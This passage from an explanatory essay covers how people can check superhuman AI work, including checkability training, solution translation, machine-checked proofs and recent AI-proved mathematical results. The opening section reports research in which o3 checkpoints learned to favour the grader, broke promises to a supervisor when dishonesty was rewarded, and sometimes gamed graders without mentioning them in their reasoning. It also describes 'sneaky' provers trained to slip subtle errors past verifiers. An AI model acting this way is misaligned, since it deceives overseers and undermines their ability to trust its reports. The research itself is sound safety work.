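A model may use a style more often just because it has read a lot about that style. Both copies read about both styles, so this effect doesn't explain a difference between them. The researchers subtract one copy's rate of using a style from the other's and call the result the grader gap. To check the measure, they trained three models, one to favour the user, one to favour the grader and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to favour.

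The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users and developers. How strongly they sided with one party over another changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

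Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
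|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it didn't believe this. An overseer who tested it only with a grader known to reward honesty would have thought that training had made it more honest.

These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the honesty comparison involves only two points in training. Still, results from other models offer support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained an open OpenAI model to cheat on programming tests. That model's average grader gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research,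 reports that the gap moved far less in a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned cheating less thoroughly.

This matters for checking because an overseer is also a kind of grader. A habit that fools one reward model may fail with a person who looks for different things, but a model that adapts to whoever appears to be judging could also adapt to that person, as far as its ability allows. That would bring it closer to the adversary in Kirchner and colleagues' soundness condition, even if nobody had trained it to deceive. Such a model would gain from misleading the overseer only on questions where the overseer would find a wrong answer more convincing than the correct one.

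Reading the model's reasoning can expose some of this behaviour. When asked for a random odd number, one late version of o3 noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It concluded in its written reasoning that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But readable reasoning can also leave the grader out. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 discussed graders in 30–32% of cases but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so they sometimes did this without mentioning a grader. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5 does not always put its reasoning about being graded into words.

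Best-of-n can't teach a model to behave this way, but developers can apply it to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. The limit of n is then relative to that trained model, not to the people it first learned to imitate. If half of the model's outputs are already optimized to please the selector, even best-of-2 could return such an output three times out of four.

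## Making strong outputs checkable: training, translation and machine-checked proof

Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions unreadable. They then tried also rewarding it for convincing a much weaker model, which stood in for a human who has to judge work beyond their own ability. They call this checkability training.

### Training a solver against a weaker judge

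The method uses a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which scores them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same school mathematics problems, in equal numbers, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises on other problems, with a prompt that tells it to be either helpful or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
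3. Once the sneaky solutions are as convincing as the helpful ones, the researchers add samples of both to the verifier's examples and start again with fresh copies of the two models.

The sneaky prover's errors have already got past one verifier, so they are closer than accidental mistakes to what the soundness condition is about.

The researchers' best version of the reward compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A solution with an above-average score gained points if it suited the prover's role and lost points otherwise, while a below-average one always lost a point. A version closer to the theory, which put correctness first and persuasion second, worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small program could tell them apart, so the verifier could probably score well by recognising the style without checking the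 mathematics.

With the better reward, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the seller's motives and calculated almost nothing. A later solution was for a problem in which two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet and a gallon covers 400. Its only mistake was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

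The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all these attacks after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds. Each sneaky prover had limited training, so more training might have let it succeed.

No person took part in this training, but it also made solutions easier for people to check. The people who had struggled with the correctness-only model's solutions also judged the helpful prover's, under the same time limit. They judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

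### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

A less accurate model can be the better choice if people can check its solutions. Suppose a readable model solves 60 of 100 problems correctly and a less readable one solves 80. An overseer who accepts 90% of the readable model's correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones will accept 54 correct solutions and four wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted work is right. If the same overseer can't judge the other model's solutions at all and has to accept them all, 80% of the accepted work is right. The readable model is better when errors do serious harm and someone else can handle the 42 problems whose solutions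 were rejected. If errors do little harm, the more accurate model is better.

The result also depends on how much weaker the verifier is:

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The method works, with similar results across the range |
| Equal | An accurate prover, but poor legibility and a verifier that doesn't become harder to fool |

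Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They didn't tune each setting carefully, so better tuning might widen the range of settings that work.

It is unclear where people belong in this table, because computing power is a poor measure of human ability. People will stay roughly as capable as they are while provers improve, so if a working range exists for human overseers, provers could eventually exceed it. A chain of verifiers, each somewhat weaker than the last, might extend the range, but the experiment didn't test one.

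### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

The tax may arise because checkability training requires a model's written working to persuade a weaker reader as well as help the model find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the working alone and training another model to turn it into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, solely to answer school mathematics problems correctly. They then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In one role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer and persuade a verifier roughly one-fifth its size. In another, the sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

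The original Llama model answered 9.6% of the test problems correctly, and the trained solver answered 57.0%. Accuracy after translation was 56.9%, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, reached 22.3%.

This shows that translation need not reduce accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the tax. Kim and Lee point out that their version of the older method could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main reason for its low score. They also ran no test with people. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round. But the RLHF experiments showed that tidy, consistent arguments can make errors harder for people to catch.

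A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps its mistakes, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must produce the most persuasive case it can for the wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. In practice they used a slightly different reward, which penalizes a wrong answer's translation if it is more convincing than average, but penalizes it even more if it is less convincing. The method therefore depends on whether the verifier, or the person it stands in for, can reject a well-written case for a wrong answer.

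A rewritten solution also might not show how the solver found the answer. If the solver guessed correctly, or made two mistakes that cancelled out, the translator might supply a sound derivation that the solver never used. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a sound derivation is a good reason to accept the answer whoever thought of it. It matters more to an overseer who wants to know why a model chose an answer. If the solver wrote in its original working that a grader rewards even numbers, a polished translation would probably leave that out.

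But the overseer can keep both the original text and its translation, and read the original for signs of the model's motives. Kirchner and colleagues prefer translation partly because training a model's reasoning to look good might also teach it to hide its intentions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

These experiments used problems with known answers. In 2026, AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics, which are a much harder test of whether people can check superhuman work. Those models were not trained purely by imitation, so the results don't show what selection alone would produce from a model that was.

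Many of the checks used Lean, a programming language for proofs. An author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument as code, and a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned from examples, so a prover could exploit flaws in what it had learned. Lean instead applies fixed rules of logic, so it accepts no invalid proof, even one deliberately written to pass, unless the checking program has a fault.

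Selecting proofs with a checker like Lean avoids the problem of persuasive errors. If a program generates 10,000 attempted proofs and keeps one that Lean accepts, generating more attempts makes success more likely without making the accepted proof less reliable. However, selecting proofs this way does not make them readable.

### The Jacobian conjecture: a quick check and a slower explanation

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. The conjecture said that if such a rule never gives the same output for two different inputs that are close enough together, then it never gives the same output for any two different inputs.

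The counterexample has three inputs and three formulas. A standard calculation, the Jacobian determinant, gives −2 everywhere, which guarantees that nearby inputs have different outputs. But three widely separated inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Calling the inputs a, b and c, the last formula is

2a − 3a²b − a³c

For the middle input, that is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required. The rest of the check takes longer but is no harder.

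According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample in a casual post on X on 20 July 2026 and credited the company's model Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with Isabelle, another proof-checking program, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. They note that Lean verifications also appeared that day.

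Checking the formulas doesn't explain why they work. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that they look like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a rule could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero, but each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to find them.

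Tao's post appeared the next day and presents an explanation that mathematicians had already begun to work out. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a further condition fixes the scale of the factors. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. If the two factors share no root, a small change can't make them exchange roots, so nearby pairs still give different products. The conjecture ruled out this combination, in which some pairs give the same product but nearby pairs never do.

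The remaining task is to describe a suitable family of these pairs using three freely chosen numbers. Tao shows by calculation that this works for one family, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. So within a day people had fully checked the counterexample and understood most of it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: simpler proofs within days

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition has up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

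An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a method whose number of steps is roughly 2 to the power of

n × (log log n ÷ √log n)

with a constant factor in the exponent. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent is smaller than cn, however small c is.

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and the company finished checking the proof in Lean the next day and published it on 26 October. Anthropic released its own refutation within hours. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but OpenAI had not checked the paper's exact claim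 in Lean.

By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that didn't aim for the best possible bound. Fortnow, who had not verified the proof, recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's. A simpler proof is good evidence of understanding, because its author has to know which parts of the original are necessary. It also gives other people a shorter argument that they can check without relying on Lean.

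On 22 November, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, roughly outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A week later, Cook (2026) reported a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that needs only elementary methods.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, are studying the proof together. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking, since the thought process is often worth more than the solution. O'Donnell's and Kintali's versions, like the output of Kim and Lee's translator, show why the result is true but not how the model came to it.

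### The Unique Games Conjecture: weeks of expert reading

The Unique Games Conjecture took people much longer to understand. It concerns large systems of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in clock-like arithmetic. The conjecture is that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, so a fast general method for this would also give fast methods for many other problems that researchers believe have none.

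On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version, among hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and scattered the properties of a central construction across many pages. The construction was unlike any she knew, and she called it "alien craziness".

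Moshkovitz asked an OpenAI model, Astra, to state what the construction achieved, and it combined claims from throughout the paper. She then spent nearly all her working time for several weeks on the proof, with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other specialists. By 30 October she had given two talks on it in Berkeley and could offer other experts what she called a mental map. She had identified the main innovation, a new kind of code, and some ingredients that could be useful elsewhere.

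The specialists came to understand a proof that had first looked alien, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's plans. But they needed about three weeks, even though they were among the best-prepared readers in the world. OpenAI released 372 results that day, and Aaronson reports that its model spent about three hours on each problem. One expert who needed three weeks for each result would take more than 21 years to read them all. Experts can divide the papers among themselves, and many will be easier than this one, but people could still fall far behind.

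Part of the difficulty comes from how models write. In AI Fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI proof that settled one of his open problems. It seemed well written but introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. He thought most people would have given up on such a complicated argument and looked for a simpler one. Limited patience tends to keep people's proofs short enough for others to read, but a model can carry on indefinitely.

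Companies can also pay people to translate a model's results. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two well-known problems in computing. Before announcing the result, the company paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to digest it and write an explanation, so readers received both together. Aaronson notes that this lets a private company choose who gets to explain its discoveries.

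### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For example, an author might define a class of objects by conditions that contradict one another. No such object exists, so any theorem about all of them is trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept it. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, expected a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to survive, but said that people had to compare the Lean statement with the paper's claim.

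This job can take far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's model also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on consistent mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the formal version with the problem and said they were satisfied after about two weeks. The formal version has around a million lines of code, and the written proof has 1,147 pages. People can therefore check this output, but the physicists said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

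A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

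The result therefore still holds, but someone who studies the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked. The same could happen with any translator that only has to preserve the final answer. An overseer who wants both assurance and understanding needs evidence that the readable and checked versions contain the same argument, and producing that evidence takes additional work.

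Ordinary human checking is also less reliable than it seems. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge also used AI to construct an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong. For 30 years the error apparently looked right to the people who relied on it, much as a shared mistake survives denoising. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says a formal proof is making people confident in the new result, but they have only just begun to digest it.

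### Plans and advice

Most of what people want from a superhuman adviser isn't a theorem. A computer could prove that a flood wall of a certain height would hold back every flood on a list, but not that the list includes the next flood, that the builders will follow the design, or that residents would rather pay for a wall than move. Comparing the formal statement with the real question is usually a small part of checking a mathematical result, but it is most of checking a plan.

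Checkability training faces a similar obstacle because it needs known answers, both to reward the prover and to tell the verifier which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope a model trained on many subjects with known answers would stay readable in subjects without them, but they couldn't test this because they trained on only one set of fairly easy problems.

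They also mention training the verifier on other signals, such as whether several attempts agree or whether an argument is convincing. But several attempts can share a mistake, and a convincing argument can be wrong. Some good judgements also can't be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain.

Translation is also harder to define for a plan. Kim and Lee could test whether a translator was faithful by comparing two numbers. A plan to evacuate a town has no single final answer to compare, and leaving out one condition, such as which bridge closes first, could change what happens. Someone would have to compare the original with the translation in detail, which is the work the translation was supposed to save. The overseer would also be in a weaker position than Moshkovitz, who could catch a mistake in Astra's explanation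 of the proof by working through the mathematics. A minister whose AI assistant misdescribes an economic plan may have nothing comparable to work through.

Parts of a plan can still be checked. A program can recalculate a budget or test software, lawyers can read the cases a recommendation cites, and engineers can examine a wall's design. These checks catch many errors, but like the soil chemist and the irrigation engineer, the specialists could approve every part and still miss a false assumption about how the parts interact.

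The time available for checking also matters. Nobody was harmed while experts spent three weeks on the Unique Games proof, but a government facing a bank run might have to act the same day. When a government can wait, it can ask for a plan that starts small and is easy to undo, and judge it by its results. This works for a new bus timetable, which a city can try on two routes before changing the rest, but not for a plan to handle a once-in-a-century flood.
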